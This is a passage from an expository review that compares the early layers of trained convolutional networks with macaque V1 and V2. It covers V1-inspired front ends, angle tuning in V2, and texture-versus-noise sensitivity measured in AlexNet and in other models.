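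Replacing the first block of ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on adversarially altered images from 16.4 to 51.1 per cent. On images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, accuracy rose only from 38.8 to 40.0 per cent, and on clean images it fell from 75.6 to 71.7 per cent. Dapello and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the network. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the full model:

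| Change to the V1 block | Adversarial images | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

The first row is the most relevant to the comparison with V1, because filters with settings spread evenly over the biological range worked almost as well as filters with the measured proportions. The robustness is therefore hardly any evidence that V1's particular mix of receptive fields helps with this task. Most of the gain in adversarial robustness depended on the noise, but adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement. The noise seems to act mainly through training, because a network trained with noise and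 attacked without it kept more than half of the gain.

VOneNets with and without noise explained V1 responses about equally well but differed greatly in robustness. Models with the same V1 predictivity can therefore behave very differently, even though a strong correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness had motivated the design.

### Adding mechanisms from the cortex

Pogoncheff and colleagues kept the filters trainable and changed the wiring around them. Besides the centre-surround filters described earlier, they added three mechanisms to the first stage of ResNet-50, which they fixed in advance as the model's V1. Local receptive fields give each position its own weights. Cortical magnification resamples the stage's input in rings and sectors, so that the middle of the image takes up a larger share of it. Tuned normalisation divides each response by the activity of other channels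 at the same place:

$$x'_c=\frac{x_c}{1+\sum_k p_k\,x_k}.$$

The weights $p_k$ form a bell curve over the channel numbers, centred half the list away from channel $c$, and training sets the curve's width. Channel order is arbitrary in an ordinary layer, but here it determines which channels suppress which, so training can place competing features half the list apart. A response of 2 becomes 1 when the weighted pool is 1, and 0.5 when the pool is 3.

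They trained the networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and tested them with the 22-property score and with explained variance:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Tuning score | Predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.3% | 0.805 | 0.295 |
| With local receptive fields | 60.9% | 0.799 | 0.300 |
| With tuned normalisation | 60.8% | 0.820 | 0.274 |
| With cortical magnification | 54.8% | 0.805 | 0.370 |
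| With all four mechanisms | 55.1% | 0.852 | 0.357 |
| All four, with adversarial training | 44.8% | 0.829 | 0.430 |

Even changing a single component affected the tuning score and predictivity differently. Magnification made the units much better predictors of neurons but left the average tuning score unchanged, because a large gain in response strength offset a large loss in surround modulation (0.820 to 0.664). Normalisation improved the tuning score slightly, by about as much as it varied between training runs, and lowered predictivity. Adversarial training, the last step, raised predictivity by 0.073 and lowered the tuning score by 0.023.

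Combining the mechanisms gave the highest tuning scores of any network on Brain-Score at the time, though still below the 0.90 of the hand-built Gabor model. The centre-surround filters added little, since the version without them scored 0.857. After adversarial training, they seemed to help surround modulation, which scored 0.733 with them and 0.673 without. Pogoncheff and colleagues report repeated runs for the single mechanisms but only one value for each combination, so small differences between combinations mean little.

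Better V1 scores did not improve robustness here. The network with all four mechanisms classified 23.1 per cent of corrupted small test images correctly, compared with 27.8 per cent for the plain ResNet-50. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower, so corruption lowered both networks' accuracy by the same 46.3 percentage points. Magnification probably explains the lower accuracy, because it always enlarges the middle of the picture, even when the object is elsewhere.

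### Later front ends and a ceiling on predictivity

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extended VOneNet by placing a fixed model of the retina and LGN before the V1 block. The two stages' gains in robustness to common corruptions added up. In the 2025 version by Piper and colleagues, the retina and LGN stage improved most V1 scores but not neural predictivity.

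A smaller experiment shows that a front end can be useful while reproducing little of V1. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, put fixed Gabor filters in front of three networks meant for small devices. They trained each network on grey images of ten objects photographed from one distance and tested it on images from the other distances. With filters of two sizes and two phases, average accuracy rose from 61.9 to 68.6 per cent for AlexNet and from 92.1 to 94.4 per cent for ResNet-18. With filters of a single size and phase, ResNet-18's accuracy was 88.2 per cent, lower than without the filters.

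All these filters have round envelopes about 0.39 of a period wide, so they all fall at the same point, (0.39, 0.39), in Ringach's plane. They have four orientations but do not vary in shape, so AlexNet's improvement did not come from reproducing the range of receptive fields found in macaques. Morita and Okuno did not compare their networks with neurons.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared models with human brain scans and normalised their scores against a reference called the NeuroAI Turing Test. The models had already reached the ceiling on linear prediction but not on representational similarity. Linear prediction can no longer rank models at the ceiling, but a stricter measure can still distinguish them.

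## Second-layer features and the angle tuning of V2 neurons

V2 receives most of its input from V1, just as the second layer of a convolutional network receives its input from the first. The obvious next step is to compare second-layer units with V2 neurons, but both are hard to describe. Boynton and Hegdé (2004), in *Visual Cortex*, write that although V2 is as large as V1 in the macaque, physiologists had found no stimulus whose effect on V2 neurons makes clear what the area contributes to vision. Second-layer weights cannot be displayed as an image and compared directly with a receptive field.

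### Displaying a second-layer unit

The simplest way to display a second-layer unit is to add up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit. Wang, Jancke and Wiskott (2013) did this in *Modeling correlations in spontaneous activity of visual cortex* for a two-layer model trained on patches of natural images. Each row of their figure shows the six filters most strongly connected to one unit, followed by their weighted sum, which they describe as an approximation of the unit's receptive field. From these pictures they judged that the second layer had learned contours, angles and junctions of edges.

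The weighted sum would be exact if both layers were linear. Rectification breaks it. Suppose the first layer contains the filters $e=(-1,1)$, which responds to a step from dark to light, and $-e=(1,-1)$, which responds to the opposite step. A second-layer unit gives each a weight of 1. The weighted sum of the filters is (0, 0), a blank picture. But if the first filter's response before rectification is $s$, the unit receives

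$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|,$$

so it responds equally to both edges. The display is blank for a unit that detects edges of either polarity.

Pooling causes a different error. An edge filter at three neighbouring positions on a row of four pixels has the weights (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Their sum, (−1, 0, 0, 1), looks like a detector of gradual change across the row and would give no response to a thin bright line, (0, 1, 0, 0). But a unit that takes the largest of the three responses responds to that line with a value of 1, the same as for a sharp edge at any of the three positions.

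A second method searches a large collection of photographs for the patches that excite the unit most. The search uses the unit's actual responses, including all the nonlinear steps. However, the patches also contain whatever usually accompanies the preferred feature, and the search can only find patterns that occur in the collection. If the unit responds to several features, the top few patches may all show the same one.

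The third method starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the unit's response, with a limit on the total contrast. For a linear unit, the result is the unit's own weights, scaled to the permitted contrast. For the unit that computes $|s|$, the search ends at either a dark-to-light edge or its reverse, depending on the starting noise. A single run therefore shows only one of the two edges the unit detects, and repeating the search from many starting points helps to find both. The images can still be strange patterns that neither the network nor an animal ever encounters, as some of Kindel's textures were.

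Physiologists studying V2 have mostly used a fourth method, in which they show a fixed set of shapes and record the responses to all of them. Researchers can show the same shapes to a network and compare a unit's responses directly with a neuron's, without needing a picture of the unit.

### Angles in V2

Ito and Komatsu (2004), in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*, provided the stimulus set that modellers have used. They recorded 114 neurons in the upper layers of V2 while two macaques fixated. Each stimulus consisted of two half-lines that met at the centre of the receptive field and extended beyond its edge in two of 12 possible directions. The directions were 30° apart, which gives 66 figures: 12 each for angles of 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°, and 6 straight lines.

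Each row of the response grid corresponds to a direction of one half-line, and each column to a direction of the other. A neuron that needs only one of the two half-lines responds along a whole row or column. A neuron tuned to the size of the angle, wherever it points, would respond along one diagonal, and a neuron tuned to the direction in which the angle points would respond along the other.

Of the 114 neurons, 91 responded selectively to the figures, and 41 (36 per cent) preferred angles between 60° and 150° to both straight lines and sharp 30° angles. About a quarter responded strongly to only one particular angle. No neuron's responses extended further along a diagonal than along a row or column, so none was tuned to angle size or pointing direction as such. Most neurons responded about as strongly to one or both half-lines shown alone as to their best angle, so Ito and Komatsu doubted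 that these neurons are angle detectors.

Boynton and Hegdé reproduced much of this angle tuning with a simple model, in which a V2 neuron adds the responses of two V1 simple cells with different preferred orientations. The model neuron's response grid has the same crossing rows and columns as a recorded neuron's. The model does not account for neurons that respond to an angle but only weakly to its parts, and it responds less selectively to curved arcs than real V2 neurons do.

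A neuron that only adds its V1 inputs can look tuned to a line or to an angle, depending on the threshold for a strong response. Suppose one input contributes 12 spikes per second when its preferred half-line is present and the other contributes 8. The preferred angle then produces 20, figures with only the first line 12 and figures with only the second 8. With a threshold of half the maximum, the neuron responds strongly along the row and column of the first line and looks tuned to that line. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it responds strongly only to the preferred angle and looks highly selective for it.

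The example also shows a problem with plain addition, which predicts 20 spikes per second for the angle and 12 for the better half-line, whereas Ito and Komatsu could not distinguish the two responses. Taking the larger input instead of the sum would remove the difference, as would some form of suppression when both lines are present.

End-stopping, in which a neuron responds less to a line that extends past its receptive field, may cause part of that suppression. According to a later project report, *Underlying neuronal mechanisms to integrate stimulus features embedded within contour stimuli* (2009), end-stopped V2 neurons represent one half-line of their best angle. Such a neuron could prefer an angle to a straight line without combining two orientations, because a straight line crosses the whole field, while each arm of an angle ends in the middle.

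### Orientation within a single V2 receptive field

In *Receptive field structure of monkey V2 neurons for encoding orientation contrast*, a 2002 conference report, Anzai, Van Essen and colleagues mapped the orientation preference of each part of a V2 neuron's receptive field. They presented oriented stimuli at random positions within the field and correlated the spikes with the stimulus sequence. The preference varied significantly across the field in 21 of 42 neurons. Many of these had neighbouring subregions tuned to nearly perpendicular orientations, an arrangement that would be suited to detecting corners.

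*Local sensitivity to stimulus orientation and spatial frequency* found less variety. In about 20 per cent of its V2 neurons, neighbouring subfields differed by more than 25° in preferred orientation, and the fields of most neurons looked like an orderly merging of V1 inputs. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because the first study counts small but reliable differences and the second does not. More than half of the neurons in the second study also had suppressive subfields, whose preferred orientations and spatial frequencies differed substantially from those of the excitatory ones. A display that shows only what excites a V2 neuron or a model unit omits this suppression.

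Liu, She and colleagues used natural images instead of designed shapes. Institute of Neuroscience's *Identification of V2 Neuronal Receptive Field in Awake Monkey* (2016) describes how they fitted each neuron with a small number of subunits:

$$R=\sum_i\big(a_i+b_ix_i+c_ix_i^2\big),\qquad x_i=S\cdot F_i,$$

where $S$ is the image and $F_i$ a linear filter. The squared term lets one subunit respond to a pattern and its photographic negative, so the model avoids the cancellation that blanks a weighted sum. The fields fell into three groups: V1-like, "ultralong" and "complex-shaped", the last with several oriented parts. The model can explain the ultralong and complex-shaped fields by convergence of V1 neurons. Brain imaging placed the ultralong fields mainly in the pale stripes of V2 and the complex-shaped ones more in the thin stripes, two of the three kinds of band that run through the area.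 A random sample of V2 neurons could therefore contain quite different proportions of angle-like cells depending on where the electrode went in.

Anatomy supports convergence. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, traced the V1 neurons that project to single orientation columns in V2. The inputs covered a broad range of preferred orientations but were strongly biased towards the column's own. This is consistent with most V2 fields being uniform and a minority combining distinct orientations. Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues (2022) likewise used a sparse combination of V1-like outputs to model V2 responses to superimposed patches of grating.

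### A sparse two-layer network and the angle recordings

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, applied Ito and Komatsu's test to a learned second layer. Their network was not convolutional. Its inputs were patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and every first-layer unit had its own weights for all 196 pixels, so detecting the same edge at another position required another unit. First-layer and second-layer units also covered the same area, whereas receptive fields in V2 are larger than those in V1.

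Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that learns to assign a high probability to the patches it sees. A hidden unit switches on with the probability

$$P(h_j=1\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(b_j+\sum_i w_{ij}v_i\big)\big]},$$

where $v_i$ are the pixels, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ a bias and $\sigma$ a constant. Learning strengthens a weight when pixel and unit are active together more often for real patches than for the model's own reconstructions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each unit's average activity near a low target, following the example of sparse coding. The targets were 0.02 for the 400 first-layer units and 0.05 for the 200 second-layer units, or about 8 and 10 active units per patch. They trained the first layer on 100,000 patches from 2,000 photographs, froze it, and trained the second layer on its outputs.

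The first layer learned Gabor-like filters. In the second layer, most weights were close to zero and a few were strongly positive or negative. Lee and colleagues displayed the second-layer units as weighted sums of first-layer filters, and many looked like long contours, corners or junctions. Because the first-layer outputs are probabilities, which cannot be negative, these pictures can misrepresent what a unit responds to, as with the blank edge detector above. The risk is smaller here because each unit has few strong weights. Lee and colleagues also measured the units' responses to actual angles, which provides a check on the pictures. The four units whose grids they show responded most when the stimulus lined up with their strongest filters.

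For the test they moved each angle across the patch to find the unit's best position, then measured the complete grid there. They left out the roughly 5 per cent of units that responded most to random coarse blobs. They compared the remaining units with Ito and Komatsu's neurons on five distributions:

- the size of the angle that gave the strongest response;
- how many figures along the row or column of the dominant half-line exceeded 80 per cent of the peak response;
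- the same count for the other half-line;
- the same count for figures with the same angle size;
- the same count for figures pointing the same way.

In the sparse network, 17 per cent of the units responded most strongly to an angle between 60° and 120°, compared with 22 per cent of the V2 neurons. The V2 figure comes from about a hundred neurons and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine without the sparseness penalty reached only 2 per cent, even in runs where its first layer had learned oriented edge filters. Networks with similar, V1-like first layers can therefore have second layers that differ greatly in how closely they resemble V2.

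All three percentages are lower than an even spread of preferences would give, because 36 of Ito and Komatsu's 66 figures have angles in this range. Both V2 neurons and model units preferred straight or nearly straight lines, or very sharp angles, more often than chance would predict.

The evidence for the other four measures is weaker. Lee and colleagues plot the distributions side by side and call the match fairly good along many dimensions, but they give no statistic for any of them. The counts also depend on how finely the directions are spaced. Their grid has 36 directions per side, while the recordings had 12. A unit that tolerates a change of 60° in one line covers about three times as many figures on the finer grid, and Lee and colleagues do not explain how they put the two sets of counts on one scale. They also do not repeat the comparison between the best angle and the best half-line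 alone, on which Ito and Komatsu based their doubts about angle detectors.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues showed the network stimuli from Hegdé and Van Essen's V2 recordings: bars, angles, arcs, circles and "tri-stars", which are three lines meeting at a point. More units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and far fewer preferred tri-stars. The same order appears in the V2 recordings. Lee and colleagues suggest that contours, corners and junctions may be basic to the statistics of natural images, which would explain why a learning procedure finds them. They do not conclude that the cortex works like their network.

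### Independent components of complex-cell responses

Other models start from complex cells, whose responses depend little on phase, so there are no opposite phases to cancel. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, simulated complex cells tuned to several frequency bands and applied independent component analysis to their responses to natural images. The resulting features combined activity across frequency bands at one place and orientation, as a sharp edge does. They drew each feature as a set of ellipses rather than a sum of filters, with one ellipse at each complex cell's position and tilt and its brightness showing the cell's weight.

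Hosoya and Hyvärinen extended this approach in *A Hierarchical Statistical Model of Natural Images Explains Tuning Properties in V2* (2015), using a new variant of independent component analysis. On his website's *Publications* page, Hyvärinen reports that they sorted the model units into types, found a new type related to corner detection, and obtained "excellent consistency with neurophysiological measurements". JST, the Japanese agency that funded Hosoya, concludes more broadly in its release *A new theory clarifies computation in the secondary visual area of primates* (2015) that V2 may acquire its abilities by learning the statistics of the images that normally reach the eyes.

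The first stage of this model is a simulation of V1 rather than learned, so the match tests only what the second stage adds. Like Lee's network, the second stage produces corner-like units from natural images. These units, like the striped fields of V1, may depend more on the images than on the learning rule.

### Angle tests and trained convolutional networks

None of the studies described so far tested the second layer of a trained convolutional network with Ito and Komatsu's angles and compared the resulting grids with V2, although others may have. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009) presents a convolutional successor to Lee's network that handles full-sized images and learns edges, object parts and whole objects in successive layers. It evaluates these features on visual recognition tasks. Zhang's group came closest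 to the missing comparison with VGG-19, but did not measure the angle tuning of its units.

The experiment would be simple to run on AlexNet. The 66 angles and 12 single half-lines make 78 images, and one location is enough if the angle is shifted in small steps to find each unit's best position. The lines need to extend past the unit's receptive field and appear both light on dark and dark on light, because a rectified unit may respond to only one of these. The half-lines are as important as the angles because they distinguish units that need both arms from units that respond to one. Testing an untrained copy of the network would show how much angle tuning comes from adding up a few random filters.

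Even a good match between second-layer features and V2 angle tuning would not single out V2. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, found that a large share of neurons in the upper layers of V1 respond selectively to complex patterns. *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas* tested V2 and V4 with matched sets of angles, intersections and arcs, and found that every shape characteristic tested substantially changed neurons' responses in both areas. An informative comparison would therefore run the same figures through several network layers and check whether the second layer resembles V2 more closely than V1 or V4.

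## Second-layer responses and the texture sensitivity of V2

Physiologists could not clearly tell V2 neurons from V1 neurons by their responses to angles, arcs and crossing lines. In 2013 a group at New York University found that responses to artificial textures could distinguish them. Anyone can show the same images to a network, and Brain-Score now uses the group's recordings to rank networks as models of V2.

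### Textures and noise with the same spectrum

Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013), in *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, made two kinds of artificial image from each of 15 texture photographs. The "noise" images have the same spectrum as the photograph (the same amount of contrast at every orientation and spatial frequency) but lack its edges and lines. The "naturalistic" images also reproduce the correlations between the outputs of V1-like filters at different positions, orientations and scales. To make one, a computer adjusts a random image step by step until these statistics match those of the photograph. Each photograph gives a family of textures that look alike but differ in detail.

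The group showed 15 samples of each kind from each family, 450 images in all, to 13 anaesthetised macaques while recording 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2. The average texture modulation index, described earlier, was close to 0 in V1 and about 0.12 in V2, which corresponds to a response about 27 per cent stronger to textures than to noise. Textures evoked significantly stronger responses than noise in 63 per cent of V2 neurons and 15 per cent of V1 neurons.

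V2 neurons have larger receptive fields than V1 neurons, but this explains little of the difference in texture sensitivity. When Freeman and colleagues compared only neurons with similar field sizes, the gap between the areas shrank by 9 per cent. Texture families that produced a higher average index in V2 also tended to be easier for people to distinguish from noise (r = 0.62), whereas the correlation for V1 was weak and not significant (r = 0.21).

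A larger online experiment with 494 texture families tested which statistics people rely on. Correlations between filters of different scales mattered most, followed by correlations across position and across orientation. A sharp edge produces correlations across scales because it excites coarse and fine filters at the same place. Earlier work on V2 had concentrated on combinations of orientations, such as angles. Freeman and colleagues suggest that angle tuning may be a special case of a broader sensitivity.

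### What a single layer of filters can detect

The noise images are a difficult control for any model with one layer of filters. Let $|H(f)|$ be a filter's gain at spatial frequency and orientation $f$, and $A(f)$ the image's amplitude there. The average of the squared response over all positions is

$$\langle r^2\rangle=\sum_f |H(f)|^2A(f)^2.$$

The formula leaves out the phases, which are the only difference between a noise image and a naturally structured image with the same spectrum. The average squared response of any linear filter is therefore the same for both.

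A rectified response, which is not squared, can differ slightly, and should be larger on average for the noise. Filters respond weakly to natural structure at most positions and strongly at a few. If these responses follow a Laplace distribution, a common description of sparse responses, their average size is 0.71 of their root mean square. Responses to noise are roughly Gaussian, so the ratio is 0.80. The index is then (0.71 − 0.80)/(0.71 + 0.80) ≈ −0.06.

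A second layer can detect the natural structure because it combines first-layer responses and then applies a threshold. Suppose two first-layer units each respond with 1 at half of all positions and with 0 elsewhere. In the texture they are active at the same positions, and in the noise they are active independently. Their sum averages 1 in both images. But a second-layer unit that computes

$$\max(0,\;r_1+r_2-1)$$

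responds only where both are active, which is half of all positions in the texture and a quarter in the noise. Its index is (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.33.

### Texture responses in AlexNet

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz tested AlexNet with these stimuli in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*. The network had not been trained on the textures or the recordings.

Laskar and colleagues first matched the scale of the network to that of the cortex. V2 receptive fields were about 150 pixels wide in the 256-pixel textures, and V1 fields were about half that width. Shrinking the images fourfold reduced a V2 field to about 38 pixels. The network's second-layer fields were 67 pixels wide, larger than the whole shrunken image. Halving the first layer's stride to 2, the change described earlier that improved the match to the recordings, reduced them to 39 pixels. First-layer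 fields are 15 pixels wide at that stride, so second-layer fields are 2.6 times as wide, compared with about 3.5 times at a stride of 4.

If the weights come from a network trained with a stride of 4, the smaller stride makes each second-layer filter combine points that are half as far apart in the image as they were during training.

Laskar and colleagues also kept only the 48 first-layer filters that are selective for orientation and the 128 second-layer filters that receive input from them. This choice is sensible because the colour half of AlexNet would have little to detect in grey textures, but it means the result describes only half of AlexNet's second layer.

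In the network, which was not fitted to neural data, the average index was −0.04 in the first layer, close to the −0.06 expected for sparse rectified responses, and 0.18 in the second. The index was positive for 11 per cent of first-layer units and 94 per cent of second-layer units. The second layer was more sensitive to natural structure than V2, and more uniformly so, but it was worse at telling the texture families apart. In a two-dimensional plot of the responses, 103 V2 neurons separated the families clearly, while the network needed about 2,000 second-layer units to do so.

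### Agreement across the texture families

Some texture families modulate V2 much more than others, so a good model should also reproduce their order. When Laskar and colleagues picked 103 second-layer units at random, the rank correlation with V2 across the 15 families averaged 0.62, much higher than for any other layer.

They then tested whether a better-chosen set of units would match V2 more closely. Their main procedure adds one unit at a time, always the one that brings the set's average indices closest to the 15 V2 values, until the set has 103 units. The error is the Euclidean distance between the set's 15 average indices and the V2 values. An error of 0.63 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.16 per family, which is larger than the average V2 index, and an error of 0.22 corresponds to a difference of about 0.06.

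| AlexNet layer | Average index | Rank correlation with V2, random units | Error after choosing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how much freedom there is in selecting units. The average third-layer unit prefers noise, yet a chosen set of third-layer units fits V2 better than a chosen set from the second layer. With hundreds of units to choose from and only 15 numbers to match, a layer can fit well if its units are varied enough. The first layer fails because nearly all its indices are close to zero.

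The errors were measured on images left out of the selection, but those images belong to the same 15 families. When Laskar and colleagues left out a whole family and predicted its index from the others, the second-layer error rose from 0.22 to 0.32 and the rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.46. A random set of second-layer units had an error of 0.37 and a correlation of about 0.62. Selecting units therefore helped little, if at all, in predicting the index of a texture family left out of the selection. The unfitted comparison, in which only the second layer resembles V2, is more convincing.

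### Training, rectification and pooling

The sensitivity depended on training. Randomizing the second-layer weights while keeping the trained first layer reduced the average index from 0.18 to 0.05, and randomizing both layers reduced it to 0.01. Stacking up to four random layers did not improve the fit. Because random weights may also differ from learned ones in size, Laskar and colleagues shuffled the learned weights within each filter, which keeps their sizes. The shuffled weights fit only slightly better than random ones, so the arrangement of the weights matters more than their sizes. For V1, by contrast, untrained networks had sometimes scored about as well as trained ones.

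Within the second layer, the match to V2 appeared only after rectification, as the two-unit example predicts. The error fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.33 after the second layer's ReLU, and to 0.22 after pooling. AlexNet then normalises each response by dividing it by the activity of neighbouring channels, which left the error unchanged. Laskar and colleagues conclude that normalisation has only a mild effect, but when they retrained AlexNet without any normalisation, the error was 0.30, which undoes most of the gain from pooling.

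### Layer two and area V2

The match between layer number and cortical area did not carry over to VGG-16. Laskar and colleagues examined the output of each of its five pooling stages and found errors of 0.63, 0.42, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.21. The largest drop came at the third stage, which follows seven convolutional layers, whereas AlexNet needed only two.

Receptive-field size is the likely reason. A unit at VGG-16's second pooling stage covers 16 pixels, and one at the third covers 44, close to the 39 of AlexNet's second layer. The correlations that define a texture extend over some distance, and a unit that covers too little of the image cannot detect them. Laskar and colleagues tried to test this by shrinking the textures further to suit VGG-16's second stage, but the images became too blurred and the errors were very high.

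The claim that layer two corresponds to V2 therefore applies to AlexNet with a stride of 2 and textures of one particular size. In both networks, texture sensitivity needs at least one nonlinear step after the first filters and a large enough receptive field. The number of convolutional layers that provide these depends on the network's design. In the cortex, by contrast, receptive field size explained little of the difference in texture sensitivity between V1 and V2.

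### The layerwise model and 103 V2 neurons

Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli used the same recordings to evaluate the second layer of the network whose first-layer filters came closest to the macaque data. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, the second layer learns without labels by the same rule as the first, but from patches twice as wide and with stronger random cropping. This doubling in width roughly matches the growth of receptive fields from V1 to V2.

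The neural predictivity scores, given as the median share of variance explained across the 103 neurons, were:

| Network | Variance explained in V2 |
|---|---|
| Layerwise model, two layers | 0.417 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.402 |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 0.397 |
| AlexNet, supervised | 0.353 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 0.320 |

In June 2024 the layerwise model had the highest V2 score on Brain-Score, despite having only two layers. It clearly outscored the supervised AlexNet but only narrowly outscored the adversarially trained networks. It predicted about 60 per cent of the neurons better than the adversarially trained AlexNet did. If the two models were equally good and the neurons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. As with V1, the score is also slightly biased towards the layerwise model, because its training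 settings were chosen as the ones that predicted V2 best.

A model can achieve much of the score without V2-like features. The steerable pyramid, the hand-built V1 model described earlier, explained nearly 30 per cent of the variance when some spatial pooling was added. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore ranked the V2 neurons by how well this model predicted their responses and compared the top and bottom quarters, with 26 neurons in each. The model explained at least 57 per cent of the variance for every "V1-like" neuron in the top quarter and at most 4 per cent for every "V2-like" neuron in the bottom quarter.

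For the V1-like neurons, only the layerwise and the adversarially trained networks beat the hand-built model. All models did much worse on the V2-like neurons, where the layerwise model led the adversarially trained AlexNet by about 5 percentage points. Adversarial training therefore improved V2 scores mainly by predicting the V1-like neurons better. The "V2-like" label is loose, though, because the group contains every neuron the V1 model fails to predict. Some may combine features in ways typical of V2, and others may respond to a property that does not vary across the textures and noise.

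The layerwise model also came closest to the order of the texture families, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the supervised AlexNet and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. With only 15 families, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, roughly 0.72 to 0.97 for the layerwise model and 0.10 to 0.84 for the supervised one. Parthasarathy and colleagues report p-values of 0.047 and 0.040 for the two differences, and neither would remain significant after correction for two comparisons. The models had also been fitted to responses to the same families. Laskar and colleagues found that agreement dropped when they held out a whole family, a test that Parthasarathy and colleagues do not describe.

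These scores, like those for V1, concern responses rather than filter shapes. Both network studies use the same 103 neurons and 15 texture families, so neither independently confirms the other. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests with more varied images.

They also froze the two layers and trained the rest of an AlexNet on top of them. On 17 sets of distorted images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, this network classified 49.2 per cent correctly, compared with 44.3 per cent for the supervised AlexNet, and its errors were more like people's. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it was less accurate, at 52.7 against 59.0 per cent. Its later layers differed slightly in design from those of the supervised network, so the better V2 match may not be the only cause of these differences.

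### Texture sensitivity without labels

The layerwise model shows that a network can acquire V2-like responses without object labels, and a different kind of model supports this. In *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) trained a two-level network to represent and reconstruct patches of natural images. Its second level also sends signals back to the first, as V2 does to V1. The first level learned Gabor-like filters. A linear classifier identified which of 15 texture families an image came from with 88 per cent accuracy using the second level's responses and 19 per cent using the first's; chance was about 7 per cent. Accuracy was 8 per cent using the second level of an untrained copy.

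The average modulation index, however, was only −0.062 at the first level and 0.027 at the second, far below the 0.12 of V2. A population can thus carry detailed information about texture families even if its units barely prefer textures to noise on average. AlexNet's second layer, by contrast, had a higher index than V2 but separated the families less well. The ranking of the two models would therefore depend on which measure is used.

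### Recordings from awake monkeys

Newer recordings also show the difference between V1 and V2, but its size varies with the conditions. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) recorded 280 V1 and 442 V2 neurons in two awake monkeys, using the five texture families that had modulated V2 most strongly in the original study. The average index was 0.01 in V1 and 0.09 in V2, compared with 0.03 and 0.22 for the same families in the anaesthetised monkeys.

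Part of the drop is probably regression to the mean, because families chosen for their high values in one experiment tend to score lower in the next. The drop also means that the V2 values Laskar and colleagues fitted are less stable than their 15-number target suggests, and that a network's average index should not be expected to match V2's to the second decimal place. Ziemba and colleagues found that single V2 neurons were about ten times less sensitive to the difference between texture and noise than the monkeys were, which suggests that areas beyond V2 develop the signal further.

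*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (Lee, Majaj and colleagues, 2025) reports how well each recording site separated textures from noise, in units of the response's variability. The averages were −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. Contrast affected V2 sites more than texture did, so they usually responded more strongly to high-contrast noise than to low-contrast texture. A network layer that responds strongly to natural structure could therefore be as good a model of V4 as of V2, and a test that includes V4 recordings and several contrasts could show which area it matches better.

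An earlier study by the same group, which used 35 texture families at a finer scale, found a smaller difference between V2 and V4. Lee, Majaj and colleagues suspect that the coarser textures in the new experiment, with spatial frequencies 2.7 times lower, weakened V2's selectivity and strengthened V4's.

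## Filter types that recur across networks and the claim that brains share them

Most of the comparisons so far start with a recording and look for the network that matches it best. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the units inside trained networks compute, started from the networks instead. They noticed that networks trained separately tend to contain the same kinds of units, and some have suggested that brains contain them too. They call this universality.

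Evidence that filter types recur across networks should be assessed separately from evidence that brains share them. Two image classifiers may share a type of unit because they learned from the same photographs or have similar designs. A match between a network and an animal is harder to explain this way, but it is also harder to establish, because researchers can't read a neuron's weights directly.

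### The catalogue of early units in InceptionV1

The most detailed list of unit types is in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which sorts all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families of similar features.

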